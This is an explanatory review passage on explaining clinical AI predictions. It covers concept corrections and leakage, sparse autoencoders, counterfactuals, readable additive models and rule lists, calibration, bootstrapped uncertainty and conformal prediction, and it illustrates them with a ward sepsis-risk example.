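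Replacing three findings with their true values fixed 18 of 22 missed cases and 45 of 55 false alarms. The researchers also shifted every other finding in proportion to its correlation with the corrected ones, which fixed all 77 errors. These results are probably too favourable. The researchers corrected only cases that the model had got wrong, so the experiment can't show how often a correction would make a correct prediction wrong. One of the "findings" was the language model's overall opinion on whether the patient had ARDS, which is almost the diagnosis. The clinician who assigned the true diagnoses had also read the notes.

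In practice, the clinician must notice which findings are wrong before correcting them. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) assumed that the clinician already knew. Under that assumption, correcting the errors raised the area under the curve by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for breast masses.

She may also correct one error and leave another. Suppose a model overestimates the joint narrowing in a knee and underestimates the bone spurs. The two errors may cancel out, so that fixing only one makes the predicted severity less accurate. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with bird photographs, using models trained to predict well once every feature was correct. They corrected the features one at a time in random orders. In 91% of those orders, the models' average error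 rose above its starting level at some point. Training the models with a penalty for corrections that increased the error reduced this to 51%. Both figures count even tiny increases.

A model that ignores corrections does no harm by this measure, but it is also useless to a clinician trying to correct it. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, found a milder version of this problem in breast ultrasound, where a radiologist might correct the model's description of a lump's margin. They compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one. Starting from the same predictions, the worst-case method reduced the harm from corrections but reduced their benefit by more in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions were worse overall. A hospital offered a "safe to correct" model should therefore check how much corrections improve its predictions,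 as well as how often they make them worse.

### Hidden information in the findings

A bottleneck model usually passes on each finding as a probability, and the exact value can carry information unrelated to the finding. Researchers call this leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but the images included no fours or fives. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the model should have done no better than chance (50%), but it was right 69% of the time. A seven and an eight get slightly different probabilities of being a four, and the part of the model that predicted odd or even had learned to use those differences.

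In a sepsis model, the difference between a 71% and a 74% probability of "poor circulation" could similarly reflect other information that the first part of the network had picked up, such as a doctor's order for antibiotics. The clinician would see a sensible finding and not know that a colleague's suspicion had affected it. If she corrected the finding, she would also erase the hidden information, with unpredictable effects on the score.

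*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the diagnosis from leakage about other findings. It argues that rounding each finding to yes or no prevents both kinds if developers train the model's two parts separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because in their tests a large enough set of meaningless yes-or-no concepts still carried a surprising amount of information about the images. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about each finding.

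Some researchers would rather keep the leakage, because a list of findings rarely covers everything relevant to a diagnosis and the extra information makes the model more accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if, roughly, the model keeps all the useful information that the findings miss, and the information about each finding stays in that finding's own part of the model. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can still do arbitrarily large harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly holds.

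A model's finding can be wrong even when its diagnosis is right. Cardiologists measure the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 ml when full and 60 ml after the beat, the fraction is 50%, the same as if it held 240 ml and then 120 ml. Training a model only to get the fraction right therefore doesn't penalize wrong volumes that are in the right ratio. *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode* (2026) warns that such volumes would mislead cardiologists, who use the full volume to judge whether the heart is enlarged.

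### Finding concepts without a list

Concept vectors and bottlenecks both need people to choose the concepts and label examples. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations, learns recurring patterns without labels. *Glyph* (2026), which applies the method to scans, reports and laboratory data, explains that a single number in a model's activations typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts. The autoencoder converts the activations into a much longer list of features, sets all but the strongest few to zero, and uses the rest to reconstruct the original activations. Because it can use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to represent a single pattern. *PSF-Med* (2026) used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features on MedGemma, a medical model for images and text. Only about 77 features were active for each piece of text, but they reproduced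 more than 99% of the variation in the activations.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two image models with 909,873 CT and MRI images. For one of the models, ten features kept 87.8% of the area under the curve for recognising anatomy, which fell from 0.91 to about 0.80. That percentage overstates how much performance was kept, because random guessing, at 0.5, would keep 55%.

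To name the features, the researchers gave MedGemma the images that activated each one most strongly and asked for a description. In a separate run, MedGemma had to pick the right description from five options. Among the 100 most coherent features in each model, it succeeded for 70 in one model and 83 in the other, while guessing would average 20. No clinician checked the names. The features corresponded to scan type, viewing plane, body part and patient demographics. The dataset excluded diseased cases, so the study doesn't show whether the method can find signs of disease.

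Wesp and colleagues also ran the method on an untrained network with random weights, whose activations contained little information about anatomy. In the best case, the autoencoder reconstructed these activations almost as well as the trained network's. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features mean anything.

*MedConcept* (2026) checked concepts from a CT model against the patients' radiology reports and, in one abdominal dataset, found little support for most of them. Some may still have been right, since radiologists don't write down everything visible in a scan. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) lists other weaknesses, including that autoencoders can learn different features when retrained on the same data. An auditor who tracked a feature named "fluid around the lung" might not find it again after retraining. Developers can still use the features without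 showing them to clinicians. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses them during training to stop a model from relying on meaningless quirks in how staff write notes.

### Showing similar patients

Software can also show the doctor earlier patients who resemble the current one. It stores the model's activations for each past patient, compares them with the new patient's, and displays the closest matches with their diagnoses and outcomes. A common measure is cosine similarity:

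cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are two patients' lists of activations. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For the ward patient, the software might return five people with a high lactate and a fast heartbeat, two of whom developed sepsis. That matches her 40% risk, but five patients are far too few to confirm it.

Patients who are close in the model's representation may be clinically very different. Heavy bleeding and infection can both cause a high lactate and a fast heartbeat. A model that receives only these two findings can't distinguish a bleeding patient from an infected one with the same values, although one needs the bleeding stopped and the other needs antibiotics. Two scans may be close because they come from the same type of machine or show the same plane. A skin-cancer model that had learned to rely on a lens artifact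 would probably match lesions by that artifact.

Wesp and colleagues tested searching for similar images using only the five strongest features of each image. For one model, the retrieved images had an average similarity of 0.954 to the original, compared with 0.976 when the search used all the activations. But they measured similarity with the model's own activations, so a radiologist might still find the images quite different. They also tried a typed request for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient. One model returned chest images, while the other returned the right body region, but they say that matching on demographics remains unsolved.

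A similar patient also may not have influenced the prediction, or even been in the training data. Influence functions instead estimate how the prediction would change if developers removed a particular training case. The most influential cases may look nothing like the current patient.

Prototype networks make predictions by comparing new scans with patches from training images. During training, a network such as ProtoPNet learns a set of typical patches for each diagnosis and ties each one to a patch from a real training image. It then compares every region of a new scan with these prototypes and calculates the score as a weighted sum of the best matches. The clinician can see which part of the scan matched which earlier image. These matches do produce the score, but the network measures similarity in its own activations, so two patches can look alike to a radiologist without matching closely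 in the network, or match closely without looking alike. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study with six clinicians in which prototypes and concept scores increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

### Changing the inputs until the answer changes

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output. For an alert, the program searches for a record x′ that is as close as possible to the patient's real record x but has a risk below the threshold:

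minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 20%

where d measures the distance between the records and f is the model. With a normal lactate and her heart rate unchanged, the ward patient's risk would be 16%, and the alert would disappear. With a normal heart rate and her lactate unchanged, it would be 22%, and the alert would stay. If the program may set only one finding to normal, the explanation is therefore "There would be no alert if her lactate were normal."

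Her Shapley chart could lead her to the opposite conclusion, because the length of a bar does not predict the effect of changing that input. If she subtracted lactate's 18 points from 40%, she would get 22%, which is still above the threshold.

A finer search might find that lactate does not have to fall all the way to normal. The result also depends on how the developers define distance, because there is no natural way to compare a change in lactate with a change in heart rate. They often scale each input by how much it varies between patients. They also need to rule out useless answers, such as a younger age, and combinations of values that no real patient would have.

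For scans, a program generates a changed image, called a counterfactual. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* compresses a chest X-ray into a list of numbers, shifts those numbers along the vector for a finding such as atelectasis, and turns the result back into an image. The clinician can compare the real X-ray with a version that shows more or less of the finding. Auditors can use such images to look for faults in a model. In the largest experiment in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 118 people rated counterfactual images above two kinds of attribution map for trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't medical experts.

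Like an attribution, a counterfactual describes the model and does not predict the effect of treatment. Koh and colleagues make the same point about bottleneck models, where correcting a finding changes a value in the model but does not change the patient. In their example, knee swelling may help a model predict arthritis, so correcting its value can improve the prediction, but causing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis.

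The 16% figure is the model's estimate for patients who have a normal lactate and a fast heartbeat. Many of them never had a high lactate, and their hearts may be racing because of pain or fever rather than a serious infection, so lowering this patient's lactate would not make her like them. If a drug slowed her heart to a normal rate, the score would fall to 22%, but the infection would remain, and the drug might reduce the blood supply to her organs. Antibiotics could lower her real risk while her lactate and her score stayed high for hours. To learn what a treatment does, researchers have to compare similar patients who did and did not receive it, ideally in a randomised trial.

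## Models and rules that can be read directly

Readable models need no post hoc explanation. Doctors have used one kind, risk scores they add up by hand, for decades. Software can now fit these scores to patient data, as well as lists of rules and models that add up a curve for each variable.

### Adding up the ward patient's risk

Suppose the hospital replaces its sepsis model with an additive model, which works out a separate contribution for each finding and adds them up. Contributions in percentage points could come to more than 100%, so the model uses log-odds instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The average patient's risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.2. The model adds 1.1 for this patient's high lactate and 0.7 for her fast heart rate:

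−2.2 + 1.1 + 0.7 = −0.4

risk = 1 / (1 + e^0.4) = 40%

The doctor can check this on paper by repeating the model's calculation. Adding 1.1 to the log-odds triples the odds and adding 0.7 doubles them, so odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, which is a risk of 40%.

High lactate adds 1.1 to the log-odds whatever the heart rate, so there is no need to average over different orders of adding the inputs, as the Shapley value does. Its effect in percentage points still varies, because it raises the risk from 10% to 25% in a patient with an average heart rate but from 18% to 40% in this patient.

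Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a more flexible version, the generalised additive model:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the baseline and each fᵢ is a curve that shows how the risk changes with one input. These curves can bend or jump to fit the data, whereas in a logistic regression every curve is a straight line. The last sum, which is optional, covers pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The software draws each pair as a coloured grid. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can delete one without raising or lowering the model's predictions overall.

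A scoring system is an additive model with whole-number points, usually for only a few findings. Rounding an existing model is a poor way to make one. If the hospital rounded both of the patient's contributions to 1, her log-odds would be −0.2 and her risk 45%. Rudin describes a program, RiskSLIM, that searches for the best whole numbers between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each item in the score. One of her collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding.

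A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the answer. The ward's list might begin, "If lactate is high and heart rate is fast, alert." The CORELS program finds the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Florida, it found three rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. A list like this gives only a yes or no, so the ward doctor would see an alert but not the 40%.

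### The model in which asthma lowered the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program learned readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The inputs described the patients' condition but not this treatment, so the program linked the lower death rate to asthma. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission could have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk of death.

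Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care. The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma but could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight for asthma by hand.

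Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120, and the researchers found that the data contained no values in that range, apparently because normal rates had been entered as zero. The model's area under the curve was 0.857, slightly higher than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843).

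An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The data include few untreated patients, so neither edit recovers their true risk, and the expert has to estimate it. If another input, such as wheezing, carries part of the same pattern, that part remains. The original curve also looks like a correct one, so the reader needs enough medical knowledge to suspect it.

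### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She says the belief, common among researchers, that readable models are less accurate is a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements such as laboratory results. She reasons that many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. She presents this as a hypothesis, supported by how often very different algorithms perform alike on the same data.

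She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could understand the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

She also argues that a readable model makes it easier to account for information the model lacks. If the ward doctor knows that a new drug is making the patient's heart race, the doctor can leave out the 0.7 in the additive model and get a risk of 25%. With a black box, the doctor would have to guess how far to lower the score. Short models also need fewer entries, which means fewer chances for error. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

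Rudin doubts that the market will produce readable models, because a company can't easily charge for a formula that anyone can copy. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how accurate readable alternatives are, so a hospital could compare a secret sepsis model with them before buying it.

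### Scans, notes and thousands of terms

*Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) accepts that readable models are preferable for simple, structured data, but argues that some of the most important medical uses of AI depend on black boxes to process complex data. Its main example is medical imaging. An additive model is little help with images or clinical notes, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist and a single word may mean little without the words around it. For images, Rudin proposes prototype networks, which she reports are about as accurate as the networks they are built from, although nobody can read how they judge similarity.

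*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also says that readable models can struggle to match the accuracy of black boxes, and argues that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Human experts' accounts of their own decisions often don't match how they reached them, yet people rely on those accounts. An approximate explanation may also help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs, but not all explanations do this reliably. The ward patient's Shapley chart, for example, was misleading about the effect of a normal lactate. *Data over dialogue* (2025) also describes a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but concludes that post hoc explanations have not yet overcome it.

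Readable models can also grow too large to follow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about five to nine items at once. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms and an area under the curve of 0.783, almost identical to that of the best black box they tested. Each term can be read on its own, but reading all of them at one minute each would take 74 hours.

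The researchers instead show the six terms that add most to a patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk, the list included 19 hospital stays in the past year. These contributions are exact, but the list omits terms that lower risk, such as the asthma term. To find such errors, a hospital also needs to look at the terms that lower risk most across many patients.

Large rule sets have a similar limit. Rudin points out that if any one of several hundred rules is enough to trigger an alert, the doctor needs to see only the rule that applied. But someone still has to check all the rules before the hospital uses the system.

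### Rules written by a language model

Writing good rules takes time and expertise. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write them. The model receives statistics on each input and writes notes on the input's medical meaning, with suggested thresholds. It uses these to write a short Python program that either follows branching rules or adds up points. The software runs the program on training patients and returns examples of its errors, including cases that the latest edit broke. The language model then makes another small edit. The software keeps every working version and selects the one that does best on separate validation data. The selected program is then fixed and runs without the language model.

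In one run on intensive care data, the first version caught about 95% of positive cases but correctly identified only about 15% of negative ones. The software selected the tenth version, which had a better balance between the two rates.

The researchers compared the method with ten others on two tasks. One was predicting depression from blood chemistry in UK Biobank, a large British research database, and the other was a prediction task in a private intensive care database. Each task had 1,000 test patients, half of them positive. With only ten training patients, the written rules were 64% accurate on the intensive care task, compared with 58% for the best alternative. On the depression task they were 53% accurate, slightly below logistic regression. With 3,000 training patients, a readable additive model was more accurate than the written rules on both depression (65% vs. 56%) and intensive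 care (74% vs. 71%).

Xu and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alerts that are correct. On these test sets, a program that flagged every patient would score 0.667. The written rules scored lower than that on depression, between 0.587 and 0.623, so these scores are weak evidence that the rules make useful predictions.

The method performed better than the others when one outcome was rare in training. In the intensive care task, when the training data had 50 patients with one outcome for every patient with the other, it was the only method that still correctly identified more than 40% of each group. But the researchers did not give rare cases extra weight when training any of the methods, a common remedy that might have helped the others.

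The same experiments are relevant to Rudin's claim about accuracy. For depression, with 3,000 training patients, the best black box was right in 69% of cases and the best readable model in 65%. In intensive care, with 1,000 training patients, the gap was less than half a percentage point. Readable models can therefore be less accurate than black boxes even on tables of measurements, although the difference may be small.

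Each branch of the program comes with a comment giving a medical reason. The program calculates exactly what the rules state, but the automatic checks do not establish that the reasons are correct. The results also depend on the choice of language model. With GPT-5.5, the depression rules caught 90% of cases but cleared only 19% of healthy people. The study used past records and did not test whether clinicians could follow the programs, spot mistakes or make better decisions with them.

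### Contracts on the evidence a rule may use

A rule can be easy to read and still use the wrong kind of evidence. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) give each rule a contract that states what kinds of evidence the rule should use. They call the contract's statements meta-predicates. Their software, AnFiSA, helps geneticists search a person's DNA for variants that might cause disease. Experts have classified more than 100 inputs by purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and the method that produced them.

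One rule excludes variants found in more than 1% of the population. Its contract requires population-genetics evidence about an individual variant, and its input matches. An AI system might replace another rule, based on known disease cases, with one based on a computer prediction because this improves accuracy on the training data. If the contract still requires clinical evidence, the software rejects the new rule before processing any patient's data.

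The researchers ran a set of rules on a public benchmark genome with 5,628,753 variants, and 55 remained. For each variant, the software can show which rule kept or removed it. One variant passed checks on data quality, frequency and whether it was known to be harmless before a rule about inheritance selected it. This was a demonstration, and the paper does not report how many of the 55 cause disease.

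The check requires only one matching input for each statement in the contract, and other inputs can be of any type. If the sepsis team required "bedside or laboratory measurements", a rule that used only antibiotic orders would fail, but adding lactate would make it pass. Preventing this would take a statement that bans certain inputs, which the software does not yet support. The framework also handles only yes-or-no rules, so it could not check a risk score.

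Geneticists have used the software in their work, but Bouzinier and colleagues call the contracts a proof of concept. They have not tested whether the contracts reduce errors, speed up audits or give clinicians better reason to trust the rules.

### Printing the steps behind a recommendation

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) uses knowledge graphs, which are networks of encoded medical facts, to link symptoms and test results to dengue, malaria and influenza. An existing system compares the patient with each disease, and the new software applies fixed rules to the results to make recommendations. For each step, the software prints the facts it used, the rule it applied, the conclusion and the reason. A hospital could store this trace in a decision log.

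The software assesses separately whether staff measured something, whether the record of it is complete, and whether the result points to the disease. In one patient, a low white cell count was recorded but not treated as evidence for dengue, while a dengue antigen test was missing. The rules can recommend the missing test without treating the white cell count as missing.

To test whether this distinction matters, the researchers built a version that treated incomplete or non-supporting evidence as missing. They ran both versions on 30 patients, checking each for all three diseases. The recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 traces. In ten dengue traces, the altered version ignored an incomplete record of thickening blood, a warning sign, and replaced urgent review with advice to rest and drink fluids. Because the software prints its rules, the researchers could find the step that caused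 each change.

A larger check covered 11,289 patients and 33,867 traces. The labels for whether evidence was available agreed in 99.29% of feature records, and all disagreements came from five repeated labelling conflicts. A separate checking program caught all 450 errors that the researchers planted in traces, such as false patient facts and nonexistent rules.

"Proof" here means a record that someone can inspect, not a mathematical proof that the conclusion is right. The record is incomplete, because some steps list at most eight findings and one omits a condition that it tested. The checks did not cover the accuracy of the disease scores, which came from the earlier system. Two clinician co-authors reviewed and corrected the recommendation rules, but the study did not test whether doctors understood the traces or made better decisions with them.

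## Showing uncertainty and whether a patient fits the model

With a readable model, the ward doctor can check on paper how the findings add up to 40%. To check whether 40% of such patients develop sepsis, she needs outcome data from other patients. She may also want to know how much data the figure is based on, and whether it came from patients like this one.

### Checking whether 40% means four patients in ten

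A hospital can test a 40% score by looking up past patients who scored close to 40%. If 80 out of 200 developed sepsis, the score was right for that group. If only 50 did, the score was too high, since their real risk was 25%. Repeating the count across all scores gives a calibration plot, with predicted risk on one axis and observed risk on the other. A well-calibrated model stays close to the diagonal. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider this plot essential. They also describe a quicker check, which divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted risks. A result of 1 means the model is right on average, although it may still overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones.

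The area under the curve measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can't detect poor calibration. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a heart attack model whose predictions are all 20 times too low. The error doesn't change the ranking, but a doctor would tell a patient whose risk is 40% that it is 2%, and the patient would go without preventive treatment.

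*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes a calibration plot for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. For patients with a predicted risk of 80%, the 95% interval for the actual risk ran from 78% to 100%. For those with a predicted risk of 20%, it ran from about 25% to 45%, so the model probably underestimated their risk.

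A model can also be accurate overall but wrong for particular groups. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* describes a model of death after stroke, fitted to 487 patients in northern Israel. The model predicted 41 deaths and 41 occurred, as expected for the patients it was fitted to. But it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients and 31 occurred, while it predicted 15.6 among Arab patients and 10 occurred. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain either gap on its own.

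Wong and colleagues compared how well the Epic model ranked patients within age, sex, race and ethnicity groups, and found no major differences beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. A given score could still mean a different risk in different groups, because a model can rank patients equally well in two groups but overestimate risk in one of them.

Calibration often fails when a model moves to another hospital. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts long hospital stays after aortic repair. The model's calibration intercept, roughly the average gap between actual and predicted log-odds, was 0.005 at the original hospital and 1.633 at a second one. The larger gap multiplies the odds by about five, so a predicted risk of 10% at the second hospital would mean a real risk of about 36%. Possible reasons include different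 discharge policies and referral patterns.

The second hospital could add 1.6 to every patient's log-odds, but Swaminathan and colleagues advise looking for the cause first. Suppose a cancer model is miscalibrated at a new hospital because its pathologists grade tumours differently. If those pathologists are about to adopt the original hospital's grading, a correction based on their old data would make future predictions worse. Knowing the cause can also help other clinics, which can use the finding without repeating the study. For example, one prostate cancer model underestimated risk partly because research studies record any family history of the disease, while ordinary clinics tend to note only serious cases.

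Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every site can run its own check, since about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. Wong and colleagues want every health system that installs the Epic model to validate it locally. Local validation seems worthwhile wherever there are enough patients, given how much the model's results varied between sites.

### Noisy data and too little data

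Even if a predicted 40% risk of sepsis is perfectly calibrated, the doctor can't know whether this patient will develop it. Patients with the same lactate and heart rate have different outcomes, and more records of the same kind would not change that. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so data from more patients would reduce it.

The allergy model in *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* has uncertainty about both individual patients and its own estimates. It estimates a 44% chance of sensitization for people with a middling level of an allergy antibody and a normal count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Some of these people are sensitized and others are not, so any one person's status is uncertain. For people with little antibody and very many eosinophils,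 the estimate itself is much less certain because it comes from only 36 participants.

Developers can measure epistemic uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw many random samples from the training patients, fit a new model to each sample, and run all the models on the same person. If the results for the ward patient ranged from 35% to 45%, all of them would be well above the 20% alert threshold. If they ranged from 8% to 75%, the alert would depend partly on which patients were in the training data. Riley and colleagues bootstrapped two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one built on 40,830 patients and the other on 500. The model built on 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

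Bootstrapping can change a decision. In another of their examples, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The fitted formula gives him a risk of 5.1%, but the average over the resampled models is 4.7%.

These intervals do not reflect every source of uncertainty. They can be narrow around a badly calibrated prediction, and they do not show what a different type of model would have predicted. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* found that models for deep vein thrombosis performed similarly overall but gave the same individuals very different predictions.

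Riley and colleagues want developers to report the uncertainty of each prediction, partly because it can reveal groups that the training data barely covered. They cite a model for chemotherapy patients that made more uncertain predictions for Black patients than for others. They do not think doctors should always share this uncertainty with patients. A risk of "30 in 100" already expresses uncertainty, and an interval around it may confuse or worry people. But a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival and thought that knowing how uncertain it was might have changed the treatment.

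### Listing the possible sources of infection

The doctor also needs to know where the infection started, because this affects which antibiotic to choose and whether the patient needs surgery. Suppose a second model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.48, urinary infection 0.35, abdominal infection 0.12 and any other source 0.05. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a list of possible sources that should include the true one for a chosen share of patients, here 90%.

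In split conformal prediction, developers set aside patients whose source of infection is known and who played no part in training. With 99 of these calibration cases, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true source from 1. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave it 0.80, the score is 0.20.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
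3. For the new patient, keep every source with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

The clinician sees "pneumonia or urinary infection".

The method assumes that the new patient is interchangeable with the 99 earlier ones. If she is, the score for her true source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method works with any model that gives each option a probability, but a poor model will produce long lists. A stricter target will also make the lists longer, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains. For a 95% target, the developers would use the 95th smallest score as the cutoff. If that were 0.90, abdominal infection would join the list.

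The guarantee holds on average over similar patients and can fail for a subgroup. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have had a transplant. The list could miss the true source in ten of them and in none of the other 80, and still be right 90% of the time. Developers can reduce this problem by calibrating each group separately, provided each has enough calibration cases. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which this approach maintained the target rate across demographic groups. The guarantee can also fail if the patient population changes, for instance when the hospital opens a transplant unit, because new patients are no longer interchangeable with the calibration cases.

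*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee is the same however few calibration cases there are, which could encourage clinicians to rely on too few. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, the actual rate for one set will usually be between about 83% and 95%. With nine cases, the guarantee is still 90%, but the actual rate could plausibly be as low as 66%.

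In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the list of possible answers contained the right one in 79.7% of cases where the model's first choice was wrong. One breast cancer patient's list had three entries, which showed that her HER2 status was uncertain and needed another test. HER2 status affects the choice of drugs. The 79.7% is hard to judge without knowing how long the lists were, since a list of every option would always contain the right answer.

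*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is also unclear how a clinician should best use such a list. The list doesn't show the ward doctor that pneumonia was more likely than urinary infection, or that abdominal infection had a 12% chance. She might consider 12% high enough to order a scan, because missing an abdominal infection could be far worse than an unnecessary scan. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the screen should probably show them alongside the list.

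### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

Conformal lists tend to grow when a case is ambiguous. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* notes that researchers usually associate these lists with noise in the data, not with gaps in what the model has learned. A patient unlike anyone in the training data may therefore get a short, confident list. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that classifiers that identify tumours from DNA can likewise give confident labels to tumour types absent from their training data. A model label can state which patients the developers left out, and software can also check automatically whether each new patient resembles those in the training data.

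*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model for emergency departments and intensive care that checks whether each patient fits the model. A neural network compresses the patient's record into a short list of numbers, which the software compares with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the list resembles neither group closely enough, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. This can happen when the patient is unusual, data are faulty or tests are missing.

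Researchers tested COMPOSER on data from two US medical centres. It labelled as indeterminate about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and about 8% from patients with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of septic patients had no usable window. In intensive care at the second centre, COMPOSER produced 85% fewer false alarms per hour than an ordinary neural network, although the share of alerts that were correct hardly differed (24.3% vs. 23.0%). COMPOSER also processed the data differently, so the indeterminate label may not explain the whole reduction.

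*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* tested a similar check on microscope slides. The check separated slides outside the model's scope from ordinary ones with an area under the curve of 0.960. The researchers assembled the out-of-scope slides themselves, and those encountered in practice may be harder to detect.

These checks can use only the information the model receives. If the ward patient were pregnant but pregnancy were not an input, the software could treat her as a familiar case.

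### Withholding an output and referring the case

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A hospital can set rules for withholding an output, for example when the patient is unlike the training data or when the uncertainty interval includes the alert threshold. Staff then need to know what to do. The developers of COMPOSER admit it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest sorting these cases by cause, so that a patient with missing results might get more blood tests.

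Staff should not assume that a patient with a low predicted risk is safe when the model's confidence is low. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease, found that about a fifth of patients had a low-risk prediction made with low confidence. These patients had substantially more events than those whose low-risk prediction was made with high confidence.

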